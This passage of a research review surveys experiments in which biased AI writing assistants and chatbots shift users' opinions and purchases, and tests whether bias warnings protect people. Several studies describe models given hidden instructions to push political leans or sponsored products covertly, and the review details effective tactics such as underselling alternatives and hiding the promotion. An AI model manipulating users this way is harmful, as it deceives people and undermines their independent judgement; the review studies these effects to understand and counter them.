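Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the designs. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some used an assistant that suggested pro-testing phrases of about 24 words. Others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without the assistant, and a control group had neither.

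On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group's. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of its influence came from leading people to put slanted views into their own writing. But some of the gap might be because the suggestions arrived one at a time, when the writer was looking for something to say, whereas people could skim the list and forget it.

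In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. For example, a participant who had typed "In my view" saw a continuation saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not move. Sorting the awareness answers by these earlier opinions would avoid relying on people's memory of what they used to think.

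Roughly three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

Many people most likely changed their opinions without noticing the slant, though these averages do not show this directly. If only the remaining quarter had moved, they would have had to shift by an average of almost two points on the five-point scale to produce the overall average shift of nearly half a point.

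### Why warnings did not help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the assistant's influence if they knew it was biased, since similar warnings have helped against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion, although the experiment could have missed a small reduction because it covered four topics and several groups.

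Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan three possible explanations for how the assistant changed people's minds, though the experiments were not designed to show how it did so. People may adjust their opinions to match what they wrote (cognitive dissonance) or infer their opinions from what they wrote (self-perception). Or writing with the assistant may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily (biased scanning).

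Each possibility suggests a reason a warning might fail. Someone who learns of the bias afterwards still remembers the arguments and has already written the essay. She could decide that the essay doesn't reliably show her real opinion, but only if she thinks the assistant influenced it, which most participants denied. Someone warned beforehand knows that the suggestions lean one way, but the warning doesn't supply the arguments they leave out.

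The wording of the warning may matter too. Dolan says that the researchers explicitly warned people about the tool's bias, while Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice that vague would be a weak test of whether knowing about the bias protects people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who saw a more pointed message implying that it favoured the party they opposed.

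Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need to see a warning alongside each slanted suggestion. Smith and colleagues did roughly this when they added live labels to a manipulative chatbot, and the labels greatly reduced its influence. It would also help to know whether the warned writers were more likely to call the suggestions unbalanced. If they were, they noticed the slant and it influenced them anyway. If not, the warning didn't help them notice the slant, and we can learn little from the result about whether noticing protects people.

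### From having ideas to judging suggestions

*Reactive Writers* (2026), by Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, examines what happens while people write. Bhat also worked on both earlier studies. The team interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewer replayed each session on screen and asked what the writer had been thinking at particular moments.

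Writers usually pause to work out what to say next. The assistant suggested a sentence after a pause of about two seconds, so the suggestion often appeared before the writer had finished a thought. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

The writer then had to decide whether she agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort than coming up with an idea. Many participants accepted anything that did not contradict their views. One had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The suggestions concerned fake news, mental health and harassment, "all of which we know are real issues". With "we know", this participant treated the harms as common knowledge, which may reflect a community norm, but one remark is weak evidence.

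After accepting a suggestion, people often shortened it, put it in their own words or added an example from their own lives. These changes made the passage more personal but usually kept the assistant's main idea.

Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything. One argued that the assistant had not influenced the essay, since they had rejected some of its suggestions. But rejecting a suggestion does not bring back the thought it interrupted, and writers could choose only among the ideas they saw. Two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting sentences without reading them to the end.

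A few people noticed the slant. One writer, who was much more negative about social media than the assistant's suggestions were, called the assistant "skewed in its agenda" and argued against what it suggested. Noticing the slant helped this writer stay critical, but the assistant still influenced which points the essay discussed.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so this analysis does not independently confirm the earlier results. People with an assistant took an average of 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, compared with about 72 seconds if the same tool had responded to the control group's pauses. The researchers infer that people spent much of the extra time evaluating suggestions.

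People were also more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had raised it. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only words the writer typed. Some of this association could run the other way, because the assistant continued what people had begun, so someone already writing about addiction would see more suggestions about it. The comparison between the two assistants is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

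### Acceptable suggestions or borrowed ideas?

Writers may have called the suggestions balanced because they fell within the writers' latitude of acceptance, Sherif's term for the range of positions a person can tolerate. This would explain why opposed writers objected more often, and why interviewees accepted arguments they had not planned to make.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that people were similarly tolerant of whole paragraphs written by AI. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote about political proposals, then received an AI paragraph based on their rating, notes or own text. The researchers asked them to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Yet separate readers, who did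 not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI was involved. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme.

In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw pop-up warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk probably does not explain the preference. Writers may have accepted some distortion in return for clearer prose. But a person can know that AI text tends to exaggerate and still not notice it in the paragraph she is reading, especially when the text exaggerates a view she already holds.

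The other explanation is that writers mistake the assistant's contributions for their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people think of solutions to practical problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, the participants tried to remember which parts they had done alone. They identified the source of the idea correctly about 92% of the time when both the idea and the sentence were their own, but only 38% of the time when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. In the latter case, they still correctly remembered who had written the sentence 79% of the time.

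This resembles what happened when writers put a suggestion about social media into their own words. But the participants in the memory experiment had a week to forget, while Jakesch and colleagues asked about the suggestions in the same session.

Studies of ownership suggest that people do not simply mistake AI text for their own. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports that users did not feel they owned AI-generated text, yet did not publicly name the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews earlier work in which AI suggestions reduced writers' sense of ownership, and whole paragraphs reduced it more than sentences did. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues found that heavy users of AI were more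 likely to say their essays were not in their own voice.

The two explanations may account for different answers. Acceptability better explains why people called the suggestions balanced, because they were judging text they saw on the screen, including text they rejected. People who denied any influence must have overlooked where their ideas came from, and borrowed ideas could explain that even if they remembered exactly which sentences they accepted. Dolan reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the standardised testing experiment who accepted no suggestions, and who could therefore have borrowed ideas but not wording. Williams-Ceci's own remark is more ambiguous, because she said that attitudes shifted "even including" such people, which could describe the average for the whole group.

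Both processes may have affected the experts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. The researchers gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help analyse data. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of several decisions. The experts followed its preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Since both options were defensible, the experts had little reason to object to either, and many seem to have treated the agent's reasons as their own.

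Researchers could start to separate the explanations using Jakesch and colleagues' public data, which record both the words people accepted and how balanced they thought the suggestions were. If accepting the assistant's text makes its slant harder to notice, then among writers who disagreed with its opinion, those who accepted many suggestions should have noticed the slant less often than those who accepted few. But this result would be hard to interpret, because people who noticed the slant may have accepted fewer suggestions for that reason.

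An experiment could avoid this problem by showing everyone suggestions but disabling the tab key for a randomly chosen half. If people notice more slant when they cannot accept text, accepting it must help to hide the slant. To test the borrowing of ideas as well, researchers could ask each writer to judge suggestions either from her own session or from that of a stranger with the same opinion. If writers find strangers' suggestions more slanted than their own, involvement in the writing affects their judgement. If they find both equally balanced, acceptability is the better explanation.

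Researchers could also ask people weeks beforehand which statements on the topic they find acceptable, and which they think most people around them would accept. The answers would identify writers who, like the dissenting tenant, disagree with their community, so researchers could test the effect of the community's norms separately from that of the writers' own beliefs.

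## Chatbots with a political lean, and warnings about it

Researchers have also given chatbots a fixed political lean, much as they gave writing assistants a fixed opinion about social media. Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, which adapts to each user, a chatbot with a fixed lean pushes everyone the same way. Researchers can therefore compare users who share its lean with those who oppose it.

### Moving Democrats right and Republicans left

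In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The versions differed only in a hidden instruction attached to each message. The liberal version was told to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" and the conservative one as a "radical right US Republican", without using words that would give this away. The researchers did not mention bias until participants had finished both tasks.

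In one task, people discussed two obscure subjects with a chatbot and gave their opinions before and after. One subject was a conservative cause, either a unilateral foreign policy or covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The other was a liberal cause, either zoning for apartment buildings or the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants. In the other task, people played a mayor dividing spare money among four services and could revise the split after getting the chatbot's advice.

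The table gives the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Each group moved about 8.4% of the budget towards the other party's priorities. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, the shifts were statistically significant for education in both groups, for veterans among Democrats and for public safety among Republicans. People whose chatbot shared their party's lean also moved further in that direction, with significant shifts for all four services.

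Opinions on the obscure subjects moved too. After discussing a conservative cause, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot had less than half the odds of such a shift as Republicans who used the neutral one. On liberal causes, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a conservative shift in both parties.

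The liberal chatbot did not increase support for liberal causes more than the neutral one did, probably because the neutral one already made members of both parties more favourable to those causes. Few people start out opposed to a law against wildlife trafficking, so a plain description may be enough to gain their support.

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasive techniques that the three versions used in the budget task. The versions stressed different considerations, such as safety and gratitude to veterans on one side and fairness on the other. In one conversation about zoning, a Republican initially agreed with laws that allow more apartment buildings. The conservative chatbot conceded that the laws can help renters, but kept returning to what "opponents argue" about crowding, traffic and property values. The participant ended up strongly disagreeing and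 thanked the chatbot for raising points they had not considered. Attributing objections to unnamed opponents can make a one-sided answer sound like a summary of a debate.

People may be harder to persuade on subjects they already care about. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with a neutral chatbot or one that framed the same facts to favour higher or lower spending. The framed chatbots moved average preferences in the intended direction. But over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring higher spending reinforced their original position, as did a third of the conservatives who talked to the one favouring cuts. Some people might have reinforced their views after a neutral conversation too. The researchers also excluded 178 people who did not finish,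 and if annoyed participants were more likely to quit, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

### Summaries of two historical events

Fisher and colleagues told their chatbots to be radical, but ordinary AI answers can also lean politically without being told to. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with accurate summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The 1,912 participants read either Wikipedia's account or one of three GPT-4o versions: a default summary, one framed as liberal or one framed as conservative. They then gave opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

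| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, even though the instructions for them only told the model to act as a historian and teacher. The result shows that choosing one accurate account over another can change opinions slightly, though GPT-4o may not have been the slanted source, since Wikipedia's accounts might have leaned the other way. In Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts.

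The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by nearly the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative framing had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives, and a further analysis gave strong evidence that it had no effect on liberals. Conservatives did not resist the liberal framing, so disagreeing with a text's slant was not enough to protect readers.

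Liberals may have recognised the conservative framing and discounted it. Shu and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4o, which tends to frame such events liberally, may have written weaker conservative summaries. Their article does not report whether readers noticed the slant. If liberals had called the conservative summaries slanted much more often than conservatives called the liberal ones slanted, the first explanation would look more likely.

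### How many people noticed the lean

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether they felt that the AI models they had used were "biased in any way". Among those who had used a liberal or conservative chatbot, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said yes. The other 46% did not call the chatbot biased, even though it had instructions to be radical.

Interpreting the 54% requires the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of people with the neutral chatbot who called it biased. The paper does not report this rate, but it can be calculated from the appendices. Fisher and colleagues scored people as correct if they called a slanted chatbot biased or the neutral one unbiased. Of the 195 people who were correct, 101 had a slanted chatbot. The other 94 had the neutral chatbot, which 111 people used, so 17 of those 111 (15%) called it biased.

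| Participants | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 51 of 95 (54%) | 10 of 54 (19%) | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Republicans | 50 of 93 (54%) | 7 of 57 (12%) | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| All | 101 of 188 (54%) | 17 of 111 (15%) | 1.12 | 0.46 |

People could therefore tell slanted chatbots from the neutral one at a rate well above chance. They also leaned towards calling a chatbot unbiased, the opposite of what the hostile media effect suggests. The topics' obscurity may explain this, because few people had a position to defend. The difference between the parties is due to three false alarms, so it is not evidence that Republicans were better judges.

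People's beliefs may have affected whether they noticed the slant, even though the two parties had equal hit rates. In each party, some people had a chatbot that shared their lean and others had one that opposed it. For example, if each party had equal numbers of aligned and opposed users, and 30% of aligned users and 78% of opposed users noticed, both parties would average 54%. Neither the paper nor its appendices give separate figures for aligned and opposed users, so we can't yet tell from this experiment whether agreement hid the slant. The researchers could find out by counting the answers for each party and chatbot version.

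In the sample conversations, people whose chatbot shared their political lean generally seemed comfortable learning from it, while some whose chatbot had the opposite lean got frustrated and argued. But people who objected were sometimes persuaded anyway. One Democrat, advised to put public safety and veterans first, replied that schools were already underfunded, but then moved 10% of the budget from education to veterans.

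### Did noticing make any difference?

Fisher and colleagues report that whether people noticed the bias had no significant effect on how much it influenced them, and conclude that those who noticed were influenced about as much as those who did not. But the analysis in their appendix could easily have missed a protective effect of noticing.

The researchers measured changes of opinion on a scale where liberal shifts are negative and conservative shifts are positive, and used a single term for noticing across both slanted chatbots. Suppose each chatbot moves people who don't notice its slant one point toward its own side, and noticing halves the shift. People who noticed would end up half a point to the right of those who didn't with the liberal chatbot, and half a point to the left with the conservative one. These differences would largely cancel out, leaving an estimate near zero even though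 noticing had halved the influence.

On liberal causes, where only the conservative chatbot had a clear effect, the cancelling would be incomplete. The estimate for Democrats is in the protective direction, −0.31 against a shift of 1.52, but it could easily be due to chance. The estimate for Republicans is almost exactly zero.

The same problem affects the paper's more hopeful finding, that knowing about AI may reduce the influence of biased chatbots. On conservative causes, Democrats who said they knew more about AI shifted further in the liberal direction, averaged over all three versions of the chatbot. That would mean the conservative chatbot influenced them less but the liberal one influenced them more.

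### Why comparing people who noticed with people who did not is misleading

A better regression would estimate the effect of noticing separately for each chatbot, but it would still compare groups that were not randomly assigned. Random assignment to a chatbot makes the users of each one similar on average, but those who noticed the lean may still differ from those who didn't, because noticing happens after the conversation begins and depends partly on it.

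In an invented example, 200 people read a slanted answer about a rent cap, and the slant has half as much influence on anyone who notices it. Readers who disagree with the slant notice it more often, but their opinions can also shift further towards it.

| Readers | Number who notice | Shift if they notice | Number who do not notice | Shift if they do not notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 opposed | 80 | 6 points | 20 | 12 points |
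| 100 aligned | 20 | 2 points | 80 | 4 points |
| All 200 | 100 | 5.2 points on average | 100 | 5.6 points on average |

The averages are almost equal, so a researcher might conclude that noticing was useless. Analyzing opposed and aligned readers separately would solve the problem here. But people also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as stubbornness or knowledge of housing policy. If stubborn people both notice more and change their views less, noticing will seem to protect people even when it does nothing. Influence can also affect noticing, since someone the answer persuaded may now think it was fair.

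*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows how badly such comparisons can mislead. Telling some participants that Donald Trump had named a Colorado judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee reduced support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among only those participants who, when asked afterwards, placed the judge's politics close to their own, the information seemed to increase support by 0.26 points.

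People who heard about Trump thought the judge was more conservative, so the group that still felt close to the judge was more conservative too. This meant comparing conservatives who had heard about Trump with more moderate people who had not.

A similar problem would arise if researchers compared only the people who reported bias in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. Someone who calls a neutral chatbot biased is probably more suspicious than the average person who calls a radical one biased. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their analysis of noticing, and say they included the analysis to match earlier research on media bias.

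Researchers could instead test how well people spot slant in other texts before they use the chatbot, so that the chatbot cannot affect their scores. But the test might make them more alert to slant. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off and considers a design that randomly asks some people before the treatment and others after. Even then, researchers need further assumptions to learn whether a treatment works better on one kind of person than another.

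Researchers can avoid comparing self-selected groups by randomly assigning something that changes how biased people think a chatbot is, such as a warning. The groups are then alike before the conversation, and researchers can compare everyone who was warned, including those who didn't believe the warning, with everyone who wasn't.

### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used this design in the ChatGPT experiment mentioned earlier, published as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs about economic policy that most academic economists reject. One was that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing, so supporters of the rent cap in the invented example might have qualified. Each person had a three-round conversation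 with GPT-4.1, which they instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. The control group got no information about bias. A second group read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that they should treat its answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A third read a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A fourth read a heavy warning, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump.

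| Screen | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | – |
| General notice | About the same | None detected |
| Light party warning | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| Heavy party warning | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The heavy warning also made complete reversals less common. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, 34.4% of the control group gave it up entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the heavy warning.

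Participants who saw the heavy warning wrote more and argued more. To measure arguing, DiGiuseppe and Robison had an AI model judge which person was more argumentative in pairs of transcripts, then combined about 60 comparisons per transcript into a score. They found little evidence that warned participants lost interest or dismissed the chatbot's points, though their measure of dismissiveness was less reliable. Arguing back may be how the warning reduced persuasion, but the transcripts are not enough to prove it. People argue during the conversation, so comparing those who argued with those who did not would have the same problem as comparing people by whether they noticed bias.

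The party warnings made people more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Democrats and Republicans read opposite descriptions of the same chatbot, and both groups became more suspicious of it. This suggests that the warnings probably lowered people's threshold for calling it biased (their criterion, in signal detection terms) without making them better at detecting slant (their sensitivity). Because the chatbot was presenting the expert consensus, the warnings also kept some people from correcting a mistake.

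### Why this warning worked and others did not

By contrast, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, warnings did not detectably reduce the assistant's influence. The two experiments differed in several ways, so any explanation for the different results is partly guesswork, though some have more support than others.

The wording of the warning mattered. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice had no detectable effect, and their figures make a reduction of more than about 17% unlikely. People may ignore the notice because they have so often seen similar small print under a chatbot's text box. The light party warning gave the direction of the lean, so people could correct for it. Reports differ on how specific the writing-assistant warning was, so it may have been closer to the general notice.

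The party warnings also presented ChatGPT as siding with the other party, which could threaten people's identity as Democrats or Republicans. Warned participants became more argumentative, which fits this explanation. But if it were right, the warnings should also have worked best on strong partisans and people who dislike the other party most, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference for either group. The details about Altman, the most openly partisan part of the message, added little to the light warning's effect.

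To test why warnings work, researchers could warn some people that the chatbot leans towards their own party. If warnings work mainly by telling people which way to correct, this one should also make the chatbot less persuasive. If they work by making the chatbot seem like an opponent, this one should have no effect or even make the chatbot more persuasive.

The warnings worked about as well whether or not the participant's party tends to hold the mistaken belief. A Republican who favours rent control, for example, disagrees with her party much as the dissenting tenant disagrees with her association. This suggests that the warnings' effect did not depend on the chatbot attacking a position the group shares. But it is weak evidence about norms, because a party's usual position is only a rough guide to what the people around someone take for granted.

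The task may also matter. In a conversation, a suspicious person can demand evidence or object, and the heavy warning led people to do this more often. Someone using a writing assistant can't argue with it. She can reject a suggestion, but only after reading it, and she still has to finish the essay.

ChatGPT's attempt to persuade was also easy to see. It restated the participant's answer and then argued against it for three rounds, so the warning gave people a reason to resist something they could already recognise. The writing assistant only continued the user's sentence, and a writer who knows the tool is biased may still not see a suggestion as an attempt to change her mind. Smith and colleagues addressed this difficulty with live labels that pointed out each tactic as it appeared.

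The contrast may also be partly statistical. If the writing assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point in the experiment with warnings, as it did in the one on standardised testing, a 28% reduction would be only about 0.13 points, which the experiment could easily miss. DiGiuseppe and Robison started with a much larger effect and had about 500 people in each group, which made a reduction easier to detect. The two kinds of warning may therefore differ less in their effects than the headline results suggest.

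Everyone in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment held the belief that the chatbot argued against, so all of them were opposed users. People whose chatbot tells them what they already think have less reason to argue with it, and they may dismiss a warning about a lean they can't see. The writing experiments included both people who agreed with the assistant and people who did not, which could be another reason warnings had less effect there. A direct test would be to give the same specific warning to aligned and opposed users of one slanted chatbot, and to some users of a neutral chatbot to see how many false alarms it causes.

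## Chatbots that promote products without saying so

In experiments on political chatbots, someone has to decide which answer counts as neutral, and participants' party loyalties affect what they notice and believe. Shopping experiments largely avoid both problems. If researchers choose the promoted products at random, they know exactly which products the chatbot favors, and those products are on average no better than the others. Party loyalty also has little to do with which novel someone reads next.

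### A bookshop with random sponsors

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American ebook readers to pick a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

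One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one of these groups, the chatbot also listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three had no further conditions, another added a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label, and in the last the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing.

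| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of sponsored choices, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The five models persuaded about equally well.

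The persuasive chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often linked it to the reader's tastes. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, but rarely made outright false claims. Readers chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot undersold the alternatives, though this is only a correlation, because the models adapted their tactics to each reader. The chatbot's answer about the rent cap similarly undersold one side.

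The stakes were low. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and about two-thirds did, although the books cost $7.40 on average. The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between the groups, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people. It could also mean that many participants did not much mind which book they got.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. With active persuasion, that was about one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so learning the full story still mattered to some of them. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the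 books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

### What the detection score measures

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who had noticed some then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A person's detection score is the share of those named books that were sponsored, so someone who names two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%. Anyone who reports no bias scores zero.

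The 17.9% for active persuasion is the share of people in that group who reported bias (22.3%) multiplied by the average share of the books they named that were sponsored (80.1%). With concealment, these two figures were 14.6% and 68.0%. Most people who reported bias could point to the right book, so the scores are low mainly because few people reported any.

Someone who notices that the chatbot is promoting something but names the wrong book scores zero. Luck can also raise scores, since a person who suspects every system and guesses at random would average about 20%.

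Every group saw some kind of promotion, so the experiment has no true false-alarm rate. A rough substitute is the share of users who reported bias when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. Those users scored 3.6% overall and 37.6% when they reported bias, which implies that about 10% of them reported it. With 10% as the false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d') was about 0.5 for active persuasion and 0.2 for concealed persuasion, compared with 1.12 for the liberal and conservative chatbots in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. The questions and tasks differed, but shoppers seem to have noticed sales talk less reliably than people discussing policy noticed a radical political lean.

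### The cost of concealment

Concealment made the chatbot's promotion harder to detect but also less persuasive. Models told to hide their aim toned down the promotion. They wrote only 29 extra words about sponsored books and described the alternatives more fairly. Differences in tactics and language statistically account for over 90% of the fall in persuasion.

The table compares both versions with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first.

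| | Active persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Additional people choosing a sponsored book | 34% | 14% |
| Additional people reporting bias | about 12% | about 5% |
| People influenced without reporting bias: lowest possible share | 12% | 0% |
| People influenced without reporting bias: highest possible share | 34% | 14% |

The last two rows are needed because nobody can tell which people would have chosen a different book without the persuasion. With active persuasion, at least 34% of people changed their choice and 22.3% reported bias. Even if everyone who reported bias was among those influenced, about 12% of the group changed their choice without reporting bias. The highest figures assume that nobody who was influenced reported bias, and that the persuasion discouraged nobody from choosing a sponsored book.

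Active persuasion probably produced more unnoticed influence in total than concealment did. If people who were influenced reported bias as often as everyone else, about 27% of participants would have been influenced without noticing under active persuasion, and 12% under concealment. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless call the concealed version the most worrying, because it still changed choices while remaining nearly invisible. A company that wanted to sell as many sponsored books as possible would not have chosen concealment here, though one that feared complaints might have.

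In both versions, between three and four additional people reported bias for every ten additional people who chose a sponsored book. This would be expected if the order to conceal simply weakened the slant. If the order had made the model better at hiding a given amount of influence, there would have been fewer reports per changed choice. The comparison is rough, partly because the concealed version was tested in a second experiment, about three weeks after the first and with new participants.

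The concealed chatbot was harder to notice but changed fewer choices, so whether it looks more or less dangerous depends on which of these a test of manipulation measures. To find out whether one chatbot is stealthier than another, researchers have to compare how many people notice the promotion when both chatbots have the same influence, which means testing several strengths of promotion.

### Labels that people did not treat as bias

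The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. That is about 17% of the effect of persuasion, but the margin of error runs from a slight increase in that effect to a cut of about 44%. The warning and labels could therefore have worked as well as the warnings that ChatGPT favoured the other party, which reduced persuasion by 23% to 28%.

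The detection score of 35.1% is surprisingly low for people whose screens marked the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot argued. Sponsored products are also normal in online shopping, so a shopper could see the label and still sincerely say that the chatbot was unbiased. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants which books the shop was promoting, and then whether the chatbot had described all the books fairly.

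### Adverts inside everyday answers

The bookshop's customers knew they were choosing a product. In *GenAI Advertising* (published in a journal the following year as *Ads that Talk Back*), Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested adverts in answers to other kinds of request. They told 179 Americans that the study was about a chatbot's personality, then had them use the chatbot for tasks such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter.

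Some people used a chatbot without adverts. Others used one with hidden instructions to mention a relevant product positively and "subtly and smoothly", and about half of them also saw a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, so there were six groups with only about 30 people in each.

The chatbot advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average. In each advertising group, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised they were adverts. One participant assumed the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Tang and colleagues report that only 51.7% of those shown the "Sponsored" link noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it.

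People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts as more helpful and credible than GPT-4o without adverts. The adverts came with web links, which some participants mistook for references. One said the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". The slant may therefore have made the answers look better supported. People gave lower ratings when the adverts were labelled, and they liked the products less when the clumsier GPT-3.5 promoted them.

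Tang and Shin (2026) say in an article about the study, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, that the adverts influenced people's choices. The evidence for this is weaker than in the bookshop, because the researchers asked people whether the chatbot had influenced them instead of recording purchases. The groups differed significantly in what they said about the products, but not in whether they said they had been influenced or had changed their minds.

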